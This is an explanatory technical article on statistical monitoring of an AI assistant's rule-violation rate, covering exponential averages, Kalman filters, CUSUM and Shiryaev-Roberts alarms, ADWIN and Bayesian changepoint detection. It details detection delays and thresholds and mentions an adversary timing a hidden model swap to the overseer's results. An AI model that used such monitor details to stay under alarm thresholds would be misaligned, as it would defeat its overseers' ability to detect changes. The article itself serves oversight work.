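Each new answer adds 1 to the total of S and F, and each discount removes a fraction 1 − λ of it, so the total settles at 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 731/733 this is 366.5. But the exponential average with the same λ is as precise as a plain average of 732 answers. In general, the effective sample size of a weighted average is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For exponential weights this equals

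(1 + λ)/(1 − λ)

which is almost twice the total count. The Beta distribution therefore has about twice the variance that chance error alone would justify. In the example its standard deviation is 0.73 points, whereas the standard error of the exponential average is 0.52. If the rate is constant, the nominal 95% interval contains it more than 99% of the time. Haerter and colleagues treat the total count as their effective number of samples. With 15 new simulations per step and a forgetting factor of 0.7, the total is 50, but the effective sample size based on the variance is 85.

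If the rate is drifting, it would be a mistake to remove the excess width by multiplying both counts by 1 + λ before computing the interval, because the variance does not account for the lag. When the rate rises by 0.00001 per answer, the corrected interval contains the present rate only about 89% of the time, by a normal approximation, and the uncorrected one about 98%. But if the drift is three times as fast as the overseer assumed, even the uncorrected interval contains the present rate only 74% of the time.

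Discounting without a new observation leaves the ratio of S to F unchanged and widens the distribution. Raj and Kalyani discount the counts of every option at every step, so the distribution widens for options that the program has not tried lately. An overseer who keeps separate counts for medical and ordinary conversations should also discount both sets at every step, because the assistant can change even when no one samples a medical answer. If one answer in ten is medical and λ is 731/733, the medical counts add up to only about 37. At a violation rate of 11%, the standard deviation is about five percentage points, so a memory that suits the overall rate may be much too short for a single topic.

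Irregular sampling raises a similar problem. If the overseer discounts once per answer and then reads nothing for a month, the interval does not widen during that month. *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (2015) makes the discount depend on elapsed time, with λ = e^(−δ/T) for a gap of length δ and a time constant T. The counts then shrink during the month, so the interval widens.

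### A rate that wanders at random

A rate can't rise forever, so steady drift can at best describe a limited period. An alternative is to assume that the rate follows a random walk, moving up or down by a small random amount after each answer. Economists were the first to ask whether exponential weights suit such a process. In 1956 Milton Friedman assumed that consumers predict their income with an exponential average of past income, which he justified only as plausible. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* recounts how John Muth worked backward in 1960 from Friedman's forecast to a process for which it is optimal, a random walk observed with independent noise. *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts* (Lang, 1987) points out that Muth's result was already a special case of one in Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis.

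The easiest derivation uses the Kalman filter, a procedure for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Let v² be the variance of each random step in the rate, σ² the variance of the noise in a score, and P the variance of the overseer's uncertainty just before a score arrives. The filter moves the estimate toward the new score by a fraction

K = P/(P + σ²)

of the distance between them. The score reduces the uncertainty to (1 − K)P, and the next random step adds v². After many scores these two effects balance, so P = (1 − K)P + v², and hence KP = v². Substituting for P gives

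K²/(1 − K) = v²/σ²

If K is small, the left-hand side is close to K², so K is approximately v/σ, the ratio of the drift's standard deviation to the noise's. The filter now gives every new score the same weight K, so it is an exponential average with λ = 1 − K. In QuantEcon's example, with v = 1 and σ = 5, the exact K is 0.181 and the approximation gives 0.2. The approximation is almost exact for the much slower drift that concerns an overseer.

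Suppose the assistant's rate typically wanders by one percentage point over 10,000 answers. The variances of independent steps add, so v is 0.01 divided by √10,000, or 0.0001. At a rate of 2%, σ is 0.14 and K is about 0.0007, which corresponds to a window of about 2,800 answers. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) converts K into a time constant of −Δt/ln(1 − K), where Δt is the time between observations. If the overseer reads 100 answers a day, the time constant is 14 days.

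When the rate wanders, exponential weights are only slightly more accurate than equal ones. A window of n answers has an expected squared error of about σ²/n + v²n/3, which is smallest at n = √3σ/v, or about 2,400 answers here. At that length, its expected squared error is 15% larger than that of the best exponential average, and its typical error is 0.40 points instead of 0.37. An overseer who already uses a window of sensible length has little reason to replace it.

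The filter also determines how wide the interval should be. Just after each score, the variance of its estimate is Kσ², or (1 − λ)σ². This is almost exactly the variance of the Beta distribution with discounted counts, whose total is 1/(1 − λ). About half of this variance is chance error, and the rest comes from movement in the rate since the older scores. The discounted counts therefore overstate the uncertainty about a constant rate but are right for a rate that wanders, if λ matches how fast it wanders.

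A fixed weight works badly at the start of monitoring. If the overseer takes the first score as the first estimate and uses λ = 731/733 from then on, that score still has a weight of 13.6% after 732 answers, so a violation in the first answer would add 13.6 percentage points to the estimate. The Kalman filter avoids this because K starts at 1 if the overseer begins with no knowledge of the rate, and falls gradually to its final value. The ratio S/(S + F) also avoids it, because its denominator is the total weight so far. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) compares a similar recursion with the Kalman filter and finds that the two give different weights to early observations. The differences are largest, and last longest, when the drift is slow.

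In a random walk the rate has no usual level, and given enough time it would wander below zero. If the rate tends to return to a usual level, the estimate should too when recent data are scarce. *Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Signal Processing* (Pérez-Cruz, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, 2013) uses a forgetting step that pulls the estimate toward its initial value and widens the uncertainty toward its initial width. The paper shows that this step is exactly right if the correlation between the quantity's values at two times is λ raised to half the gap between them. An overseer who knows from long experience that the assistant's rate stays near 2% can do the same by letting the counts decay toward those of a Beta distribution centered on 2%.

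Scores of 0 and 1 don't follow a normal distribution, so the Kalman filter is only the best linear method, meaning the best weighted average of the scores. The best weights depend only on variances and correlations, so the same formula also covers a rate that stays constant for long periods and then jumps by a random amount. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found one suspected change every fourteen months, which at 100 answers a day is one change in roughly 42,000 answers. If the rate typically jumps by two points, v is again about 0.0001, and the best exponential average is equivalent to a window of about 2,900 answers.

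That average is a poor compromise, even though no other fixed set of weights does better over the whole period. After a year without a change, its standard error is still 0.26 points, compared with 0.07 for a plain average of the whole year's answers. After a jump, the estimate takes about ten days to move halfway to the new rate. For this reason, Hammer and Yazidi consider a constant λ unsuitable for long stable periods separated by jumps. An overseer of such a system does better to keep every score until there is evidence of a change, then discard the old ones.

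## How does a monitor decide that behavior has changed?

An overseer who keeps every score until the system changes needs a way to tell when the old rate no longer fits the scores. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a score under a suspected new rate divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the assistant has been breaking its rule in 2% of answers, and the overseer wants to detect a rise to 4%. A violation is twice as likely at the new rate, so its ratio is 2. A compliant answer is slightly less likely at the new rate, so its ratio is 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

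If the scores are independent, the logarithms of their ratios can be added. Each violation adds 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the running sum, and each compliant answer subtracts 0.0206, so one violation offsets about 34 compliant answers. The sum falls by an average of 0.0063 per answer while the true violation rate is 2%, and rises by an average of 0.0079 when the rate is 4%. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains how change-point detection is based on detecting this change in direction.

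### The CUSUM rule

The statistician E. S. Page published the best-known method in 1954. It is called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", and it keeps a single number W, which starts at zero:

W ← max(0, W + log-likelihood ratio of the newest score)

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. W can't fall below zero because a long record of good behavior would otherwise hide a later change. After 10,000 answers at 2%, a plain running sum would be about −63, and if the rate then doubled, the sum would need about 8,000 more answers to return to zero. CUSUM instead measures how far the sum has risen above its lowest point so far. That height equals the log-likelihood ratio for a change that began on the date that best fits the record, so the overseer doesn't have to guess the date.

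For scores of 0 and 1, the rule amounts to counting violations. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) uses an equivalent form that adds x − k for each score x, where k depends on the two rates. Here k is 0.0289, so W grows when violations exceed 2.89 per 100 answers. If the rate drifts gradually and steadily from 2% to 4% over 2,000 answers, it passes 2.89% only after about 890 answers, and W tends to fall back to zero until then.

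The Page-Hinkley test, a variant common in machine learning monitoring software, replaces k with the average of all scores to date plus a small tolerance. The overseer doesn't have to specify either rate, but the average moves toward the new rate after a change. Suppose the rate doubles after only 1,000 answers, and the tolerance is 0.89 percentage points, so that the test starts out equivalent to the CUSUM above. After another 410 answers, the average has risen to about 2.6%, and each new answer contributes half as much excess as it did just after the change.

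CUSUM has long been used outside AI. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), its first major practical use on yes-or-no outcomes was in surgery, where Steiner and colleagues tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable level. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) also describes its use on an AI system that analyzed audio recordings for signs of COVID-19.

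### Where to set the threshold

A threshold of b guarantees an average run length (ARL) of at least eᵇ, so a threshold of ln(10,000) ≈ 9.21 gives an ARL of at least 10,000 answers. W would need 14 violations to reach that threshold, even if they were consecutive.

The guarantee follows from a related statistic, R, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting dates instead of taking the largest:

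R ← (1 + R) × likelihood ratio of the newest score

While the rate stays at 2%, the likelihood ratio of a new score averages 1, because 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.96/0.98 = 1. R therefore grows by an average of 1 per answer, so the average value of R at an alarm equals the average number of answers before the alarm. A rule that raises an alarm when R reaches 10,000 thus has an ARL of at least 10,000. CUSUM uses only the largest term of the sum, which can't reach 10,000 before the sum does, so its ARL is at least as long.

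This guarantee can be extremely loose. With a threshold of 9.21, the ARL in the example is about 2 million answers. Compliant answers carry so little evidence that many neighboring starting dates fit almost equally well, so the sum is far larger than its largest term. A threshold of about 4.0 is enough for an ARL of 10,000, so an overseer who relies on the guarantee to get that ARL will wait much longer than necessary for every real alarm.

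Calculating or simulating the ARL is therefore better than relying on the bound. The overseer still can't always get the exact ARL it wants, because scores of 0 and 1 move W in coarse steps. In *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence*, no threshold gave an ARL between 400 and 800 for a change from 10% to 90%.

### How short can the delay be?

In 1971, the statistician Gary Lorden introduced the idea of minimizing the worst-case delay, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. By this criterion, the best rule among those whose ARL is at least some chosen value is the one with the shortest average delay when the time of the change and the scores before it are as unfavorable as possible.

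Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches the optimum as the ARL grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal for any ARL. CUSUM's delay is longest when the change comes while W is at zero, so an overseer can find the worst-case delay by simulating an already changed system with W starting at zero.

*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) calls Lorden's criterion overly pessimistic because it assumes the worst in two respects. Whether this pessimism is a fault depends on what causes the change. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) derives the criterion by letting the time of change depend on the scores in the most damaging way. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe this as an adversary who watches the scores and chooses when the change happens. A reseller who secretly substitutes a cheaper model could time the switch this way if it could see the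 overseer's results, but an ordinary software update would not depend on them.

The theory also says roughly how long the delay must be:

delay ≈ ln(ARL)/D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old, which is the average log-likelihood ratio of a score after the change. If the rate goes from p₀ to p₁,

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) explains the delay intuitively. The monitor must collect ln(ARL) units of evidence before it may raise an alarm, and each answer's score supplies D units on average. With an ARL of 10,000, a rise from 2% to 4% gives a D of 0.0079 and a delay of about 1,160 answers, while a rise from 2% to 10% gives a D of 0.084 and a delay of about 110. The second rise is four times as large, but each answer supplies more than ten times as much evidence.

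These are first-order figures, meaning that the ratio between the formula and the true optimum approaches 1 as the ARL goes to infinity. At an ARL of 10,000 they are much too high:

| New rate | Formula | Actual average delay of a CUSUM tuned to that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 4,160 answers | about 1,000 answers |
| 4% | about 1,160 answers | about 410 answers |
| 10% | about 110 answers | about 63 answers |

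The formula is inaccurate for the same reason as the guarantee. It assumes a threshold of 9.21, when about 4.0 is enough for a rise to 4%. The error is largest for small changes. The formula is still useful for comparing one change with another and for showing how much a longer ARL delays detection.

Making false alarms rarer adds surprisingly little delay. Raising the threshold by 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, makes the ARL about ten times as long. After a real change, W rises by an average of D per answer, so reaching the higher threshold takes about 2.30/D more answers, however long the ARL already is. For a rise to 4%, that is about 290 answers. The actual average delay is about 410 answers at an ARL of 10,000, 690 at 100,000 and 980 at a million. Under the earlier rule based on batches of 100, raising the trigger from seven violations to eight made false alarms only about four times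 rarer but added more than 1,100 answers to the delay.

### When the model of the scores is wrong

Moustakides's result assumes independent scores, a single lasting change, and known distributions before and after it. Scores from AI systems are often not independent. If the assistant's violations always come in pairs, the monitor counts the same evidence twice. W then moves in steps twice as large, which has the same effect as halving the threshold, and the ARL drops from about 10,000 answers to about 1,900.

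Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a generalized CUSUM for dependent data. It calculates the probability of each score given all earlier scores, so if violations came in pairs, the second would add no evidence of a change. The rule is again asymptotically optimal under certain conditions, but the overseer has to model the dependence correctly, which is harder than taking only one answer from each conversation.

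Itkin shows how much a poor model of the scores can delay detection. The study treats the start of a hallucination, a passage unsupported by the model's source material, as a change point within a single answer, and measures delay in tokens. At an ARL of 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM that assumed normal distributions for the 33 measured features took 41 tokens. A neural network that learned its own score took 11 to 13 tokens when it caught the start of a hallucination, but it caught fewer than a third of them. Itkin proves that a monitor with an imperfect score collects evidence at a rate below D, and estimates that the learned score collected less than a quarter of the evidence in the features.

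A CUSUM tuned on one AI system may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) took detection rules developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. Within 33 turns, the CUSUM flagged 6 of the 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule on another score flagged 11 and 16 of these dialogues, respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. These samples are small, but they give an overseer good reason to set the threshold separately for each system.

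### Detecting a rise of unknown size

An overseer usually knows the old rate fairly well and the new one not at all. The simplest answer is to tune the CUSUM to one plausible new rate and accept a longer delay for others. With the threshold set for an ARL of about 10,000 in each case, the average delays are:

| True new rate | CUSUM tuned to 4% | CUSUM tuned to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 1,070 answers | about 1,750 answers |
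| 4% | about 410 answers | about 590 answers |
| 10% | about 80 answers | about 63 answers |

A detector tuned to 4% takes 17 extra answers to detect a jump to 10%, while one tuned to 10% takes 180 extra answers to detect a rise to 4%. The overseer should therefore tune to the smallest rise that matters. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) supports this choice by proving that, under certain conditions, a set of possible new distributions has a least favorable member, and a CUSUM built for it minimizes the worst-case delay over the whole set. If the overseer cares about every rate of 4% or more, the least favorable distribution is the one with a 4% rate.

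The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) method instead estimates the new rate from the scores. For each date the change could have started, it finds the rate that best fits the scores since then and calculates the log-likelihood ratio for that rate. Suppose 8 of the last 100 answers are violations. A CUSUM tuned to 4% gives a log-likelihood ratio of 3.65, while the GLR method, which uses the observed 8%, gives 5.28. Searching over rates also raises the ratio for chance patterns, so the GLR method needs a higher threshold for the same ARL. A mixture method averages the likelihood ratio over many possible rates, weighted by how plausible the overseer considers each one.

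Both methods asymptotically detect a change as fast as a CUSUM that is given the new rate. But they generally can't just update a single number, so they have to go back over past scores. Using only a recent window of scores reduces the work. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the GLR method has a simple recursion if the number of candidate rates is finite, since the overseer can run one CUSUM for each.

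Running several CUSUMs at once is hardly worthwhile in the example. Three CUSUMs tuned to 3%, 4% and 10% would each need an ARL of 30,000 to keep the combined ARL at 10,000 or more. Together they would detect a rise to 10% after at most about 76 answers on average, compared with 80 for the single CUSUM tuned to 4%. Detecting a rise to 4% could take them up to 540 answers on average, compared with 410. Veeravalli and Banerjee likewise report that the robust rule can be significantly better than the GLR method at moderate false-alarm rates. A second CUSUM is useful if the overseer also wants to detect falls. For a fall from 2% to 1%, each violation subtracts 0.693 from its score and each compliant answer adds 0.0102.

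### How probable is it that a change has happened?

CUSUM does not use any information about how often changes occur. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev took a Bayesian approach in the 1960s, assuming that each new observation has the same small probability ρ of being the first after the change. The monitor then tracks the odds that the change has already happened:

odds ← (odds + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × likelihood ratio of the newest score

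The monitor raises an alarm when the probability that behavior has changed is high enough. If the rule's assumptions hold, no other rule detects a change with a shorter average delay for the same probability of a false alarm.

When ρ is very small, the odds divided by ρ follow the same recursion as R, the sum over all starting dates. An alarm rule based on R is called the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, after Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts, who proposed it in 1966. In the example, a single violation roughly doubles R, so a threshold of 10,000 gives an ARL between 10,000 and about 20,000. This guarantee is much tighter than the one for CUSUM.

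In the Bayesian view, a change may still be unlikely after a single alarm. At the rate of suspected changes that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found, an overseer who reads 100 answers a day would see one change about every 42,000 answers. If R has just reached 10,000, the odds of a change are 10,000 to 42,000, a probability of 19%. Even at the highest value R can have when an alarm sounds, the probability is only 32%. A CUSUM with an ARL of 10,000 would likewise produce about four false alarms for every real change.

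Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, assume that the monitor restarts from zero after each false alarm and that the real change comes only after many of them. They show that the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure then has the shortest average delay of any rule with the same average time between false alarms. These assumptions describe the overseer's position better than Lorden's worst case does. Still, the choice between Shiryaev-Roberts and CUSUM, the optimal rule for Lorden's worst case, matters less than this result suggests, because both have the same first-order delay.

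### What happens to the behavior model after an alarm?

An alarm means the old scores may no longer describe the system. To decide which ones to drop, the overseer has to estimate when the change began. CUSUM provides this estimate without extra computation, because the most likely change point comes just after W was last at zero. The overseer removes earlier scores from the behavior model, keeps the rest, and restarts the monitor. Xie adds that the overseer may also have to suspend and rebuild guarantees calibrated under the old behavior.

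The date of the change is only an estimate, and neighboring dates often fit almost as well. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) constructs a set of plausible dates. Each date up to the alarm is a candidate, and the method rejects a candidate if the scores between it and some other date fit it too poorly. The method works with any detection rule, and in the simplest version the overseer needs to know only the distribution before the change. It can also produce a range for the new rate.

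The true date falls within the set with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but only if the alarm is not false. Saha and Ramdas prove that every method needs this condition if the detector has a finite ARL. Such a detector eventually raises an alarm even when nothing changes, and then no date up to the alarm is correct.

The remaining scores are few and biased. With a threshold of 4.0, the alarm typically comes about 300 answers after the last zero. For W to reach 4.0 by then, those answers must contain 15 violations, a rate of 5% with a 95% Wilson interval of 3.1% to 8.1%. If the true rate is now 4%, this estimate is somewhat too high, because the alarm comes when violations have been unusually frequent.

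After a false alarm, the error is much worse. A chance run of violations that sets off the monitor looks just like the start of a real change, so the overseer again keeps about 300 answers with a violation rate of about 5%. The true rate is still 2%, which lies outside the interval. An overseer who wants an unbiased estimate should leave out the answers that triggered the alarm and use only later ones. This makes the estimate even more uncertain at first. At a violation rate of 4%, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points after 300 new answers and 0.62 after 1,000. Reading more answers a day for a while shortens this uncertain period and helps show whether the alarm was real.

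A false alarm also wastes good data. If the overseer has 10,000 answers at a constant rate of 2% and discards all but the last 300, the standard error of the estimated rate rises from 0.14 to 0.81 percentage points, even without counting the bias. At 100 answers a day, the overseer needs 97 days to get back to 10,000. With an ARL of 10,000, false alarms are frequent enough that the behavior model is based on fewer than 1,000 answers nearly a tenth of the time.

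Keeping the old scores after a real change is also harmful, because they hold the estimate near the old rate. The overseer can reduce both problems by using two thresholds. When W reaches about 4.0, it investigates and reads more answers but leaves the behavior model alone. It drops the old scores only when W reaches about 8.5, where the ARL is a million. For a rise to 4%, W reaches the second threshold about 570 answers after the first on average, or about six days at 100 answers a day. With this second threshold, there is about one false reset for every 24 real changes. The overseer should archive the dropped scores so that it can restore them if the alarm turns out to be false. Bayesian run-length models avoid a single irrevocable decision by keeping several possible change dates at once, each with its own probability.

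## Can a monitor learn how much history to keep?

A fixed window or forgetting factor suits only one speed of drift. Several methods instead use the incoming scores to adjust how much history they keep. The overseer then doesn't have to guess how fast the system changes, but still has to choose another setting, such as a confidence level, a step size or an expected frequency of changes. These choices have a large effect when violations are rare.

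### ADWIN tests every split of the window

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, the best-known adaptive window. ADWIN keeps the longest run of recent scores that is statistically consistent with a constant average. After adding each new score, the program checks every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε for any split, it drops the older part and tests what remains. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

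Let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of scores in the older and newer parts, n their total, and m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁). The basic threshold is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m))

where δ is the false-alarm probability that the overseer accepts at each step. The n inside the logarithm allows for the many splits tested. Since m is always smaller than the smaller part, a handful of new scores can cause a cut only if they differ greatly from the old ones.

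This threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores between 0 and 1 and so has to allow for the largest possible variance, 0.25. At a violation rate of 2% the variance is only 0.0196. For practical use, Bifet and Gavaldà therefore give a threshold based on the observed variance σ² of the scores in the window:

ε = √(2σ² ln(2n/δ)/m) + 2 ln(2n/δ)/(3m)

The first term is a multiple of the standard error of the difference between the two averages. The second term raises the threshold when one part is small and the normal approximation is poor.

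Suppose the window holds 10,000 answers with 200 violations, followed by 1,000 answers with 40, and δ is 0.05. For the split between them, m is 909 and σ² is 0.0213. The basic threshold is 8.7 percentage points and the variance-based one is 3.4. The averages differ by only 2 points, so ADWIN keeps everything. If violations continue at exactly 4%, the variance-based threshold falls below 2 points after about 3,140 new answers. The basic threshold never falls that low, because m can't exceed the 10,000 old answers. ADWIN detects larger changes much sooner, and a jump to 10% causes a cut after about 265 new answers.

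Bifet and Gavaldà state two guarantees in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*. If the true average has been constant throughout the window, the window shrinks at a given step with probability at most δ. If the window can be split into two parts whose true averages differ by more than 2ε, it shrinks to the newer part or less with probability at least 1 − δ. The first guarantee is weak for a monitor that runs all the time, since a δ of 0.05 would permit a false cut every 20 answers on average. Real false cuts are far rarer because the thresholds are cautious. The paper also defines m as twice the value used here. This makes the basic threshold smaller by a factor of 1.4, which is too small for Hoeffding's inequality to support the guarantees.

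Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, found a gap in the original proof, which treats the window's length as fixed even though it depends on the scores. They repaired it with a bound that holds for every possible window at once and a slightly different threshold. They proved that over T observations with M sudden changes, the average error of ADWIN's estimate is at most of order √(M/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound holds however small the changes are, because a change too small to cause a cut biases the estimate only slightly. If the rate instead drifts by at most b per answer, the average error is of order b^(1/3), as it is for the best fixed window.

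These results describe how the error shrinks but not its size. For 10,000 observations, the bound that Komiyama and colleagues use allows the average of a full window to be wrong by up to 3.7 points, which is more than the assistant's violation rate.

### Forgetting factors that adjust themselves

An adaptive forgetting factor changes the length of the memory gradually instead of cutting it abruptly. Monti, Lorenz and colleagues (2015) used one in *Measuring the functional connectome 'on-the-fly'* to track changing connections between brain regions, so that the memory would be short just after a change and long during a stable period.

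The usual method asks, after each new score, whether a slightly different λ would have predicted that score better. The overseer keeps a discounted sum of scores A and a discounted number of answers N, so the estimate is A/N. When a score x arrives, λ changes as follows:

λ ← λ − 2ηg × (A/N − x)

Here η is a small step size and g is the derivative of the estimate with respect to λ, meaning how much the estimate would rise if λ had been slightly larger all along. The overseer then adds the new score to the sums with A ← λA + x and N ← λN + 1. Two more running numbers supply g. They start at zero, and each update of A and N also updates them, using the values of A and N from before the update:

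A′ ← A + λA′
N′ ← N + λN′
g = (A′ − (A/N) × N′)/N

The last line uses the updated sums. Limits on λ keep it from discarding nearly everything or from never forgetting.

After the violation rate rises, older scores are lower than recent ones, so a longer memory would lower the estimate and g is negative. A violation scores above the estimate, so the update lowers λ. A compliant answer raises λ a little. While the estimate is still below the new rate, the reductions outweigh the increases on average, and the memory shortens. Larger errors lower λ systematically only if a shorter memory would have reduced them.

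When violations are rare, chance dominates this process. Suppose λ is 731/733, equivalent to a window of 732 answers, and the violation rate doubled 366 answers ago, from 2% to 4%. The estimate is now about 3.26% and g is about −2.7. A violation lowers λ by 5.2η, and a compliant answer raises it by 0.18η. On average, λ falls by only 0.04η per answer, with a standard deviation of 1.06η. At that rate, the accumulated reduction would take about 700 answers to equal one standard deviation of the accumulated noise, and by then the estimate would have largely adjusted. With a step size η of 0.001, a single violation would cut the equivalent window from 732 answers to about 250. An overseer using this method should choose a much smaller step or use a less erratic score, such as the judge's raw grade instead of 0 or 1.

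*Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (Jiang and Bodenham, September 2026) applies the same update to whole distributions. Its method, OKAFF, converts each observation into a long list of numbers, called features, using a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two observations are. With a suitable kernel, any change in the distribution of the observations changes the average of these features. OKAFF compares each new observation's features with a discounted average of past ones and adjusts λ to reduce the squared distance between them. It raises an alarm when the squared length of the discounted average leaves a calibrated range. Only the average can change in a distribution of zeros and ones, so the kernel is useful only for richer scores, such as grades from 0 to 100 or several measurements of each answer.

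Jiang and Bodenham tested OKAFF on simulated observations of 20 numbers each. They introduced a change after 100 observations and set thresholds for an average run length of about 500. Keriven and colleagues' NEWMA compares two averages with different fixed forgetting factors. MMDEW and Online RFF MMD are other kernel methods.

| Method | Delay when every mean rises by 1 | Delay when every variance falls to 0.3 | Correct detections in the two tests |
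|---|---|---|---|
| OKAFF | 9.1 observations | 12.7 observations | 95%, 94% |
| Online RFF MMD | 4.1 observations | 25.0 observations | 91%, 88% |
| MMDEW | 179 observations | 671 observations | 78%, 83% |
| NEWMA | 764 observations | 861 observations | 58%, 59% |

A detection counts as correct if it comes within 1,000 observations of the change and no false alarm precedes it. NEWMA's poor results are partly due to the short start-up period of 50 observations.

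OKAFF had the best or joint best F₁ score on 17 of 28 real series in which people had marked the changes. F₁ combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes found. OKAFF averaged 0.78, compared with 0.75 for MMDEW, 0.69 for NEWMA and 0.65 for Online RFF MMD. The margin over MMDEW is hard to interpret because the researchers tried 80 combinations of settings for OKAFF but only 20 for MMDEW, and used the marked changes to pick each method's best combination for each series. The methods also differ in more than how they forget old data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of an adaptive λ.

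Adapting the forgetting factors makes false alarms harder to control. The paper's theorems assume factors that are fixed in advance and approach 1, but OKAFF's factors depend on the data and stay below an upper limit. Jiang and Bodenham therefore set the final threshold using simulation and data from before the change.

### Keeping every possible age of the current regime

ADWIN and adaptive forgetting both use one memory length at a time. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) instead assigns a probability to every possible run length r, the number of scores since the last change. If r is 0, a change has just occurred and the next score will start a new regime.

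For each run length, the overseer stores its probability P(r) and a Beta distribution based on only the latest r scores. Let πᵣ be the probability that this Beta distribution gave to the score that has just arrived, and let H be the hazard rate, the assumed probability of a change at each step. Every run either continues or ends:

new weight of r + 1 = P(r) × πᵣ × (1 − H)
new weight of 0 = the sum of P(r) × πᵣ × H over all r

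Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. Probability shifts from runs that predicted the score badly to those that predicted it well.

In a small example, the hazard rate is 0.1 and every violation rate is equally likely at the start of a regime. The first two answers are compliant and the third is a violation.

| Run length | After a compliant answer | After a second compliant answer | After a violation | Chance that the next answer is a violation |
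|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 6.9% | 16.0% | 66.7% |
| 2 | | 83.1% | 7.4% | 50% |
| 3 | | | 66.6% | 40% |

Before the third answer, the probability of a violation was 1/4 under the run with two compliant answers, 1/3 under the run with one, and 1/2 under a new regime. Weighting these by the probabilities of the runs and adding them gives 0.281. The probability of the longest run therefore falls from 83.1% to 0.831 × 0.25 × 0.9/0.281, or 66.6%. Averaging the last column, weighted by the probabilities beside it, gives a 46% chance of a violation on the fourth answer. Counting all three answers would have given 40%.

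With a constant hazard rate, the probability of run length 0 is H whatever the latest score was, so an overseer who watches only that number will never detect a change. The evidence appears later, as probability moves from one long run length to several short ones.

Averaging the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities, avoids an abrupt reset. Suppose there is a 60% probability that a run of 10,000 answers with a 2% violation rate is continuing, and a 40% probability that the rate changed 300 answers ago to 5%. The forecast is 3.2%, which is the right rate for predicting the number of violations. But neither possibility has a rate near 3.2%, so the overseer should report both instead of a single interval around the average. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes the same averaging as a way to make forecasts robust to changes.

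The hazard rate, H, determines how much evidence a monitor needs to detect a change. At 100 answers a day, H would be about 1/42,000 for the endpoints in the log-probability study and about 1/6,000 for "deepseek-chat". Reducing H tenfold delays detection about as much as making a CUSUM's ARL ten times as long. *BLAST* (2025) recommends basing H on knowledge of how changes arise, with a constant as the natural choice when such knowledge is missing. For instance, an overseer could raise H on the day of an announced release.

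The range of violation rates the overseer considers possible after a change also matters. If it treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it expects a typical new regime to have an implausibly high rate. Suppose 500 answers contain 20 violations. That result is only 1.2 times as probable under this belief as under a constant rate of 2%, but it is 10.7 times as probable under a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 24, which has a mean of 4%.

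Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on measurements from a well, stock returns and the dates of mining disasters. They compared the inferred run lengths with visible jumps or known events, but did not measure how long the method took to detect a change or compare it with other methods. The method treats the rates of successive regimes as unrelated, so when a provider withdraws an update, the monitor has to learn the old rate again. It also assumes that the rate is constant within a regime, which is false under gradual drift. Computation grows with every score, but the overseer can drop run lengths whose probability is negligible.

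### How close can an adaptive window come to the best one?

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) proves that a monitor that doesn't know the drift can do nearly as well as one that does. The algorithm starts with a window containing only the newest score and keeps doubling it as long as the average of the latest 2r scores stays close to the average of the latest r. When the two averages differ by more than chance should produce, it stops and uses the latest r scores. It doesn't need to estimate the drift, and such an estimate is often impossible when there is only one observation at each moment.

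Each window length has a chance error and a drift error, which is the largest difference between the present distribution and any earlier one in the window. With high probability, the algorithm's error is at most a constant multiple of the smallest sum of the two over all window lengths. If nothing changes, the algorithm uses at least half of the data. If the distribution moves at a steady speed, the error grows with the cube root of that speed, as it would if the window had been chosen with the speed known. When the distribution moves back and forth but stays close to its present state, old data remain useful and the algorithm keeps them, so it can do better than a window chosen only from a limit on the speed.

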